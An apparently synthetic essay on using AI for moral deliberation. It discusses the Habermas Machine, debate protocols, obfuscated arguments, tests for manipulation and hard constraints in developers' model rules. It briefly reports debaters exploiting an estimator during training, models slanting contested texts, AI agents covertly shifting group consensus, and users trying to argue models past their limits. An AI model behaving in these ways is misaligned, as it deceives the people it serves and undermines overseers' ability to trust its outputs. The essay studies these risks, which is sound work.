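Suppose the judges agree on every fact about the father and must decide whether the daughter may keep lying to him. In her town, 60% of people put his relief first and 40% put honesty first, and no argument moves them. If researchers pick 11 judges at random, there is a 75% chance that the majority will allow the lie. The calculation is the same as before, but the 60% is now the share of the town that holds a certain value, and the 75% is the chance that a jury returns the town's majority view, whether or not that view is correct.

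In a neighbouring town with the opposite proportions, a jury of 101 would forbid the lie about 98% of the time. Larger juries would move the two towns towards the same answer about the medicine, provided that judges in both were right more often than not, but they make the towns' verdicts on the lie differ more reliably. Whoever chooses the jury therefore chooses the answer, perhaps without meaning to. For example, recruiting judges online leaves out many people of the father's age, who might see the matter differently. Giving extra weight to confident judges raised accuracy when Carro and colleagues pooled answers to factual questions, but here it would only give more power to people who are sure of their values.

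Simulating a jury with AI models would not avoid the choice. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of models ended up agreeing more than the people they were imitating. The task was a logic puzzle, and I expect the models to do no better on a moral question, where there is no correct solution to explain the agreement.

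A moral realist can reply that one of the towns is wrong. On that view, each person in the first town does have some chance of being right, but nobody knows whether it is nearer 60% or 40%, and the votes look the same either way.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems need some fact about which answer is correct that does not depend on the size of the group, its discussion or its vote. That fact can be a norm that a society has already settled on and need not be an objective moral truth. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell give the example of a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. In some communities the right answer may be at least half, and researchers could find that out by asking earlier players what the second player should return. Jurors can be mistaken about such a norm, so adding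 more of them helps, but not when the norm itself is in dispute. If agreement among the jurors is what makes an answer right, a jury cannot be wrong, so a larger one cannot be more reliable.

### What to do when the disagreement lasts

When judges still disagree after good debates, the people who run the system can report the disagreement, act only on what all sides accept, wait, or bargain.

Reporting the split means telling the daughter that most people in her town would allow the lie, that a large minority would not, and why. The online platform Polis does something similar by having participants vote on one another's statements and grouping people who vote alike. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives, contrasts this with systems that produce a single consensus statement, and mentions methods for choosing several statements that represent each camp in proportion to its size.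 A report like this doesn't hide the disagreement, though its results depend on whom the researchers asked. It also leaves the daughter to decide what to say when her father asks where his wife is.

An action that all sides accept would solve her problem, if one exists. Perhaps she and her brother would both be happy for her to say "You're missing her tonight" and fetch the photograph album, which avoids both lying and breaking the news of the death again. An AI system that can search hundreds of possible replies might be good at finding one like this. But as more people have to accept an action, fewer actions qualify, and if everyone has a veto, the person with the most unusual view has the most power.

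Irving and Askell trust waiting most as a fallback, because it gives people time to gather more data and leaves them where they would have been without a powerful AI system. This argument is persuasive when the action is new and hard to undo. If people disagree about whether to flood a valley for a reservoir, for example, they can wait a year and still choose either option.

The case for waiting is less persuasive when waiting is one of the options in dispute, or when there is no time to wait, as with a donated kidney that must be transplanted quickly. Delay can do harm even when a decision is less urgent. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how the United States reformed its rules for allocating kidneys, which had counted time on the waiting list and expected years of life. Patients and doctors objected that the rules might disadvantage the elderly and ignored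 medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula with ten variables won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. Patients who did badly under the old rules presumably continued to do so during that time. Irving and Askell's comparison with a world without powerful AI also gets weaker over time, because once a hospital relies on an AI system to run its waiting list, switching the system off would harm some patients too.

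In a bargain, each side accepts something it likes less than its own view. The daughter might stop adding details to her story if her brother stops volunteering the truth on Sundays. The terms will depend partly on what each of them can refuse, and their father has nothing to bargain with. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a voting rule that would protect smaller groups by giving them veto power in proportion to their size. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it.

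Suppose ten relatives vote on 20 draft rules for a care home. Seven put "Staff may say whatever keeps a resident calm" first, and three put it last. It wins under majority rule. The proportional veto lets the three block it, along with the four other drafts they like least if they agree on which those are. The seven can likewise block up to 13 drafts, so at least two survive. Chooi and colleagues tested the idea only on preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people. They also warn that the range of drafts has to be acceptable to the voters. If 19 of the 20 drafts offend the minority, blocking five of them achieves little.

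### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to find common ground with AI is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Groups of about five people in the UK considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. A language model then drafted 16 statements meant to express what the group had in common, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule used the predicted rankings to select one statement.

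The system repeated this simulated election to produce several statements, which the members themselves then ranked. Each member wrote a private criticism of the winning statement. The system used these criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members voted again. The process took about 15 minutes per question, and the members never spoke to one another.

The experiments involved 5,734 people, including 200 who formed a demographically representative citizens' assembly. In one experiment, the researchers trained some participants, none of them professional mediators, to write group statements and paid them a bonus for winning. Group members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

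Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other. A group that splits four to one scores 60, and one that splits three to two scores 20. The score rose by about 8 points on average in the main experiments, equivalent to one person in every five groups changing sides. It did not rise among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so private mediation may matter more than AI.

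In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. The researchers estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so criticism gave dissenters more than their share of the text. But people's own views more often moved toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. It isn't clear from the experiment whether dissenters found the majority's reasons convincing or were readier to give way once they saw their objections in print.

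In the citizens' assembly, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements had caused such shifts, but they checked only their own system, which they had trained for the task. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that widely used language models slant texts on contested topics in consistent directions when drafting or improving them.

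### Later tests and criticisms

Chooi and colleagues object that the machine's voting rule favours majorities. Minorities had influence on average, but nothing guarantees them influence in a particular group. If a slight majority of voters preferred one insulting statement to 99 interchangeable neutral ones, the rule would select the insult.

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different worry in a letter to *Science*, which MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises. Participants may have trusted the machine because they thought it was objective, without understanding its designers' choices about ranking and training. Other people trust it less, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points to research in which the prospect of AI mediation made certain groups less willing to take part.

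Newer experiments with other systems have had mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), small groups divided money between charities, and people were about as satisfied and felt about as well heard with an AI facilitator as without one. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied 24 Korean groups, each with three senior members and one junior. When an AI made its own counterarguments, the junior members felt less isolated and more satisfied. When the AI instead passed on the junior members' messages, the juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, because the seniors discounted messages they thought were the AI's own opinion. Dissenters may therefore benefit more from an AI that makes its own arguments, as a debater does, than from one that passes on theirs.

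Some critics reject the aim of the Habermas Machine. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that its design gives people a secondary role in their own deliberation. Habermas agreed at least that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025). The philosopher Alessandro Volpe objects that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026).

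### A statement people endorse

Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse their machine's statement because it reports the discussion fairly, including what remains in dispute. They call this "settled disagreement", and do not claim that the machine determines who is right. The machine also does not check facts, so a group with false beliefs may get a false statement that everyone likes.

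If it is wrong for the daughter to lie, a verdict that she may is mistaken, however many people like it. A group statement fails if the members don't recognise their views in it, or if they signed it for bad reasons. A group can therefore endorse a mistaken view, and half of its members may refuse to accept a correct verdict. Endorsement still has a value that a verdict lacks, because people are more likely to keep a rule they live under if they helped to write it. But their signatures can mislead outsiders. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that AI agents shifted what groups of people agreed on by taking part as ordinary members, and that the result may look just like a consensus people reached by themselves.

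Debate could help to check such statements. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the machine's developers admit that in very large groups, a system that seeks endorsement may produce bland statements, and that it would be hard to tell whether it had invented some of the opinions behind them. They suggest that other AI systems could criticise the statement or debate it. For example, one debater could claim that the statement leaves out an objection that 200 people raised. The judge could check this by reading a few of their submissions, even if the question the group was discussing has no known answer.

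The daughter and her brother might both sign a statement that they want their father to be calm and to be treated with respect, and that they will try the photograph album first. The statement does not cover what to do on the evenings when he looks at the pictures for a while and then asks again where she is.

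## When a strong argument should not change your mind

On evenings when the photograph album doesn't work, the daughter still has to decide what to say. She has never managed to answer the AI system's argument for the lie. How much that should influence her depends on how likely she was to find a good answer if one existed.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose she finds no flaw in a sound argument and finds the flaw in an unsound one with probability d. (A flaw can be a false fact, a bad inference or a value premise she would reject on reflection.) If she finds nothing, the odds that the argument is sound are multiplied by 1/(1 − d).

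| Chance that she would find a flaw (d) | If she began 10% sure the argument was sound | If she began 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% | 51% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% | 91% |

In the original conversation, d was probably low because she felt guilty, had to reply on the spot, and might not have thought of the best objection for another hour. Debate should raise d, because a second AI system is rewarded for exposing the flaw, but only if that system can find it.

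### Flaws that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. They had found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater used a vague word and later chose whichever meaning suited him, his opponent could cross-examine a copy of him that hadn't seen the later argument. When the debaters were people, a teammate stood in for the copy. But Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for obfuscated arguments.

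One simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take any known method far too long. Bob claims it is prime. He picks a number X and says there is no factor between 1 and X, and none between X and RSA-2048. Alice knows at least one of these statements is false, but she can't say which without making progress on finding the factors. She can only say that Bob has made a mistake somewhere, and Bob can say the same about her proof that the quick test works. A judge who checks small pieces of both arguments will find that Alice's are always correct and Bob's almost always are.

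Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat debate, because Alice might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking her proof. But in physics, they built false arguments that they could not tell apart from honest ones. The dishonest debater looks for a claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and supports his answer, then defends it in the same way. After many repetitions, he is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. One had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a part to favour the honest side.

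A moral argument can hide a flaw in the same way. Suppose an AI system argues in forty steps that the daughter should sell her father's house, although he always refused to sell it. Each step sounds reasonable, but at one of them the meaning of "what he wants" changes from what he wanted when he was well to what he wants this week. If she checks four steps at random, she has a 10% chance of picking the faulty one, so finding nothing wrong should raise her odds that the argument is sound by only about a ninth. An opposing debater who also missed the change would give her little more reason to trust the argument.

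### Rewarding doubt instead of refutation

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice picks a part, says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and breaks that part down in turn. After several rounds, the remaining question is small enough for a human judge to answer. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. Bob's score is the reverse of hers. (Before the last round, the rules compare Bob's figure with what his own later figures imply, and later rounds count for more.)

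Suppose Alice's claim needs all ten of its parts to be true, but one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a part, says that 90% is too low, and the judge rules on it. She gains 0.1 if the part is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. She would do no better by saying that 90% was too high. If all ten parts had been true and Bob had given the same figures, she would have gained 0.1 every time by saying that 90% was too low.

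Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this well in general with only moderately more computing power than Alice, but the guarantee has several conditions:

- An honest Alice must know the right answer to every part of her argument.
- Her argument must be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts make only a small difference to the conclusion.
- Bob must know what Alice knows. Irving, replying to comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), explains that this is reasonable if both are copies of one model but fails if Alice is much stronger.
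- The judge's answers at the end must be right.

A stability number, ρ, measures how sensitive an argument is to changes in its parts. An argument that needs all ten of its parts has ρ = 10, and one that rests on a comfortable majority of its evidence might have ρ = 4. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows by a factor of roughly ρ with each round. Over five rounds, the total factor is about 1,000 when ρ = 4 and 100,000 when ρ = 10. Bob's effort also rises steeply with the number of parts. The proven bound on it includes a factor of 512 if Alice splits each claim into three parts and about a billion if she splits it into ten.

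If stability fails, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest one still can't expect to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say the method needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. The first version of their paper defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem incorrect, and they have since corrected the error. Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments, because the new rules do not solve the physics examples that she and Christiano started from, in which one wrong step can ruin the conclusion.

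In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe a small attempt to train debaters under these rules, using questions about long passages of text. They report that the debaters learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. They blame the training method rather than the size of the model, but the model has only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about what stronger systems would do.

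Some moral arguments could be stable because they have several separate reasons behind them. A case for the daughter's lie might rest on her father's calm, his trust in her, his past attitude to white lies and the strain on the family, and it might still hold without any one of these. But many philosophical arguments are chains in which every step must be right. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

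Independence is also hard to judge. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable, but they ask whether a human judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent. For example, "he sleeps better", "he cries less" and "he asks fewer questions" may all be effects of the new medicine. Intuitions about ten moral cases may likewise all come from one prejudice.

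The hardest condition to meet is that the judge must be right, especially when the debate's last question is how much honesty matters. In the same discussion, a commenter noted that Alice could exploit a judge who systematically rates pleasant claims as more probable. Irving agreed that consistent human bias is a serious problem and can make the method unsafe whatever the debaters do.

### Arguments that change what people value

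Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, thinks the danger goes beyond single debates. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argues that a good long-term future depends on answering many philosophical questions correctly, and that people find these questions very hard. He first saw three ways AI could turn out well. People could solve the problems in advance and build the answers into AI. They could come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that understanding into AI. Or AI systems could learn to reason philosophically from people. He later added two more. People could pause for a long time to reflect before taking any irreversible step, or AI systems could defer to users, enough of whom care about getting philosophy right. He doubts any of the five is likely under competitive pressure.

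Part of the difficulty is that people can't check philosophy quickly. A computer can check a formal proof, and a programmer can run a program to see whether it works, but philosophers usually test an argument with more argument, sometimes for centuries. A company could train a model to do better philosophy by having professional philosophers grade its arguments, but this would reward whatever sounds convincing to them. Dai fears that AI systems will become very good at persuasion before anyone knows how to tell good philosophical arguments from persuasive ones. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he also discusses the worry that AI systems' wisdom may lag behind their skill at coding, maths and science.

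AI systems could have the same weakness. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments like Peter Singer's that some moral reactions are leftovers of evolution and should be dismissed. Accepting such an argument would mean drastically changing human values. A system that accepted one might abandon the values its developers had given it, and Dale and Saad think a system that did so would probably be vulnerable to other kinds of failure too.

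Some people are more hopeful about AI. They think that if developers can build assistants that do what users ask and have no philosophical aims of their own, users can find objections, compare theories and think for longer than they could alone. They would rather wait for such assistants than try to solve the hardest problems now. Others reply that Dai treats being unsure of the answer to a question that has one the same as being undecided between incompatible ways of thinking when there is no fact about which is correct. They argue that people have less to get wrong in the second situation.

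Hopeful readers can also point out that people manage to be decent without a finished moral theory. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it hopes the same is true of its model Claude.

The last reply is convincing for ordinary conduct, since nobody needs a theory of value to be kind to a confused man. It is weaker for questions that people have never faced, where ordinary decency gives little guidance. The appeal to assistants without aims of their own is also incomplete, because such an assistant can still consistently favor one kind of answer, as the models that cleared Reddit users of blame did, and its users may mistake that bias for the result of their own reflection. Even without a bias, the order in which it raises cases can determine what a person concludes.

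### Telling persuasion from manipulation

People who cannot easily check a conclusion can still examine how the speaker persuaded them of it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) argues that existing safeguards focus on the harmful outcomes of persuasion and neglect harms in the process. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. Manipulation is a harm of process even when it leads someone to a true belief.

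One message can give a person a relevant reason and also make it hard to weigh that reason against others. Suppose an AI system truthfully tells the daughter that her father wept for an hour after hearing the news, and does so at midnight, just after she has said how guilty she feels. She ought to consider that fact, but the timing makes it hard for her to consider anything else. Three practical tests help with such cases, though none is reliable alone.

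**Would the same technique have worked for the opposite view?** If a warm tone and a sad story would have persuaded the daughter to tell the truth just as easily, they are no reason to prefer the lie. But good methods can also support both sides. The two debaters over the kidney each used fair comparison cases, and each moved the judge. Supplying facts works for either side too. A technique might also be manipulative even if it would not have worked for the opposite view. Flattery, for example, is much better at persuading people that they may do something than that they are to blame.

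**Does the new view survive delay and a hostile critic?** This test raises d, the chance of finding a flaw. The daughter could wait a week and then ask a different system to attack her conclusion as hard as it can. Most of the persuasion in the British policy conversations would have failed this test after some months. But people can also lose sound views over time and keep bad ones. The critic can also mislead her by winning through eloquence without exposing a flaw.

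**Would the speaker disclose the method?** A debater loses nothing by saying "I chose this example because it resembles your own case." It would be more awkward to say "I wrote twelve replies and sent you the one that a model predicted would move you most", even if every claim in the chosen reply were true. Hackenburg and colleagues used that method. A dishonest speaker will lie about the method, and an AI system may be unable to report its method accurately, because training can reward a habit without giving the system an accurate account of why it has it. Disclosure may not protect the listener either, since naming ChatGPT as the source hardly changed its influence in the experiment by Krügel and colleagues.

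The tests are more useful together because they fail for different reasons. An argument that passes all three deserves more weight than one the listener simply can't answer. But an obfuscated argument could still pass them, since the speaker may sincerely believe it, would gladly publish every step, and has no trick that would persuade people of the opposite. If the critic can't find the flaw within a week, the listener's d is still low.

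### Holding firm on purpose

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends sometimes refusing to be moved by a strong argument. A friend in business had complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even when it was unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that teaching people this skill would be a terrible idea.

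As a young man, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different chronology of the ancient world, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously right, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. This stopped only when he read other unorthodox historians, who were just as convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history, and decided to accept what the academic experts believed, however good the next argument sounded. In the terms of the table above, his d was close to zero, meaning that false arguments seemed about as convincing to him as true ones. Finding an argument convincing therefore gave him almost no evidence that it was true.

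Alexander thinks many sensible people meet clever arguments for bizarre conclusions, can't refute them, and carry on as before without noticing that they do this. People who act on every argument they can't answer may end up in a cult or worse.

The obvious objection is that a bigot can reason the same way. Suppose a landlord won't let flats to immigrants. A tenant shows him that his reasons apply equally to people he does accept. He has no reply, but he says that clever people can prove anything and keeps his rule. In the debate game, he is a judge with a wrong moral sentiment that no argument can change, and he has a respectable-sounding reason for keeping it. If everyone had always reasoned like this, arguments against many old injustices would have had little effect.

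Alexander's refusal rested on evidence that he was a bad judge of ancient history in particular, since he had believed several incompatible theories in turn. The landlord has no such record with arguments about fairness. Alexander also ignored convincing arguments on every side, whereas the landlord probably welcomes a weak argument for his own rule, which is ordinary belief bias. Finally, the landlord's mistake harms the people he turns away, while nobody suffers if Alexander is wrong about the Bronze Age.

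These differences reduce the problem for moral questions but don't remove it. Alexander could fall back on historians, who can check their claims against inscriptions and ruins. Ethics has no group of experts with a comparable record, so someone who distrusts every moral argument will usually fall back on what people around him think, and those people may share his prejudice. The best substitutes for expert opinion are judgements shared by people with very different interests, such as that torturing someone for fun is wrong. Most people couldn't answer every clever argument against that judgement, but that is rarely a good reason to give it up.

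The action an argument supports also matters. The daughter can admit that she can't fault the case for selling her father's house and still refuse to sell, because she couldn't undo the sale if she found the flaw next month. She has less reason to refuse if the unanswered argument is for trying the truth once more, or if the tenant's argument is for letting one flat. People can protect themselves from skilled persuaders by requiring stronger arguments for drastic or irreversible acts, and they lose less this way than by ignoring arguments altogether.

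### Rules for AI systems that meet clever arguments

Developers also have to decide when a strong argument should not sway their models, which receive far more clever arguments than any person does. Suppose a model resists 9,999 out of 10,000 attempts to talk it into something dangerous. If people try a million times, about a hundred attempts will succeed, and the people who made them can share what worked.

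Anthropic has published *Claude's constitution*, a long document on how it wants Claude to think and behave. Its primary author is Amanda Askell, who also devised the bicycle example and wrote with Irving about human judges; she and Carlsmith wrote much of the text. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it generally prefers to give reasons and rely on judgement, because people can apply rigid rules badly in situations that nobody foresaw. The exceptions are a few "hard constraints", which forbid some especially dangerous acts whatever the context. Fixed lines make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test.

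Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 edition) says Claude should not cross its hard constraints, even when an argument for doing so seems compelling or is one Claude came up with. Claude may call the argument interesting and plausible and still decline. Anthropic accepts that a constraint might sometimes be wrong in a particular case. Outside the hard constraints, Claude may reach unusual conclusions when it discusses ethics, but it should act conventionally by default. If its reasoning leads to a serious conflict with values that most people share, it should suspect the reasoning.

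Anthropic compares Claude's role in contested moral questions to that of a judge or civil servant who serves people on all sides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information and not volunteer opinions on divisive subjects such as abortion. This reticence covers questions on which informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, not questions with a clear factual answer. Claude should also be willing to make the best case for a view it does not hold, in terms that people who hold the view would accept. Anthropic gives Claude a version of the disclosure test as well. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable revealing, something has probably gone wrong.

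OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models, takes a similar approach in its 2025 editions. Models should describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly, without making weak positions look equal to strong ones, and should not steer users towards an agenda. OpenAI counts selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints as steering, which would include an accurate but one-sided case for the daughter's lie. The Model Spec also sets fixed limits. A user's message cannot change how a model interprets the higher-level rules, whether the message contains a command, a moral plea that thousands will die, or a logical argument that the rules permit the request.

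Under both sets of rules, a model can lose an argument to a user and still refuse to do what the user asks. This is a narrower form of Alexander's policy, because it restricts what the model does but lets it discuss almost anything. When *Claude's new constitution* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter worried that a model relying on its own ethical judgement could always give a complicated reason for a suspicious act, that some staff would find the reason convincing, and that the company might then fail to treat the act as a warning. These rules address that worry, because there is less to argue about when a model crosses a fixed line.

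If a hard constraint is drawn in the wrong place, no user can persuade the model to cross it, however good the argument. The developer has to revise the rule, which is slower but gives people time to look for flaws in the argument. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* describes a deeper difficulty. Philosophers have not settled what values are, so an AI system that reasons well about the subject should be uncertain too, and that uncertainty may be hard to combine with complete loyalty to the values its developers chose. Hard constraints avoid this conflict only for the few acts they cover. For everything else, such as advising the daughter, the model still has to decide how far to trust an argument that neither it nor the user can refute.
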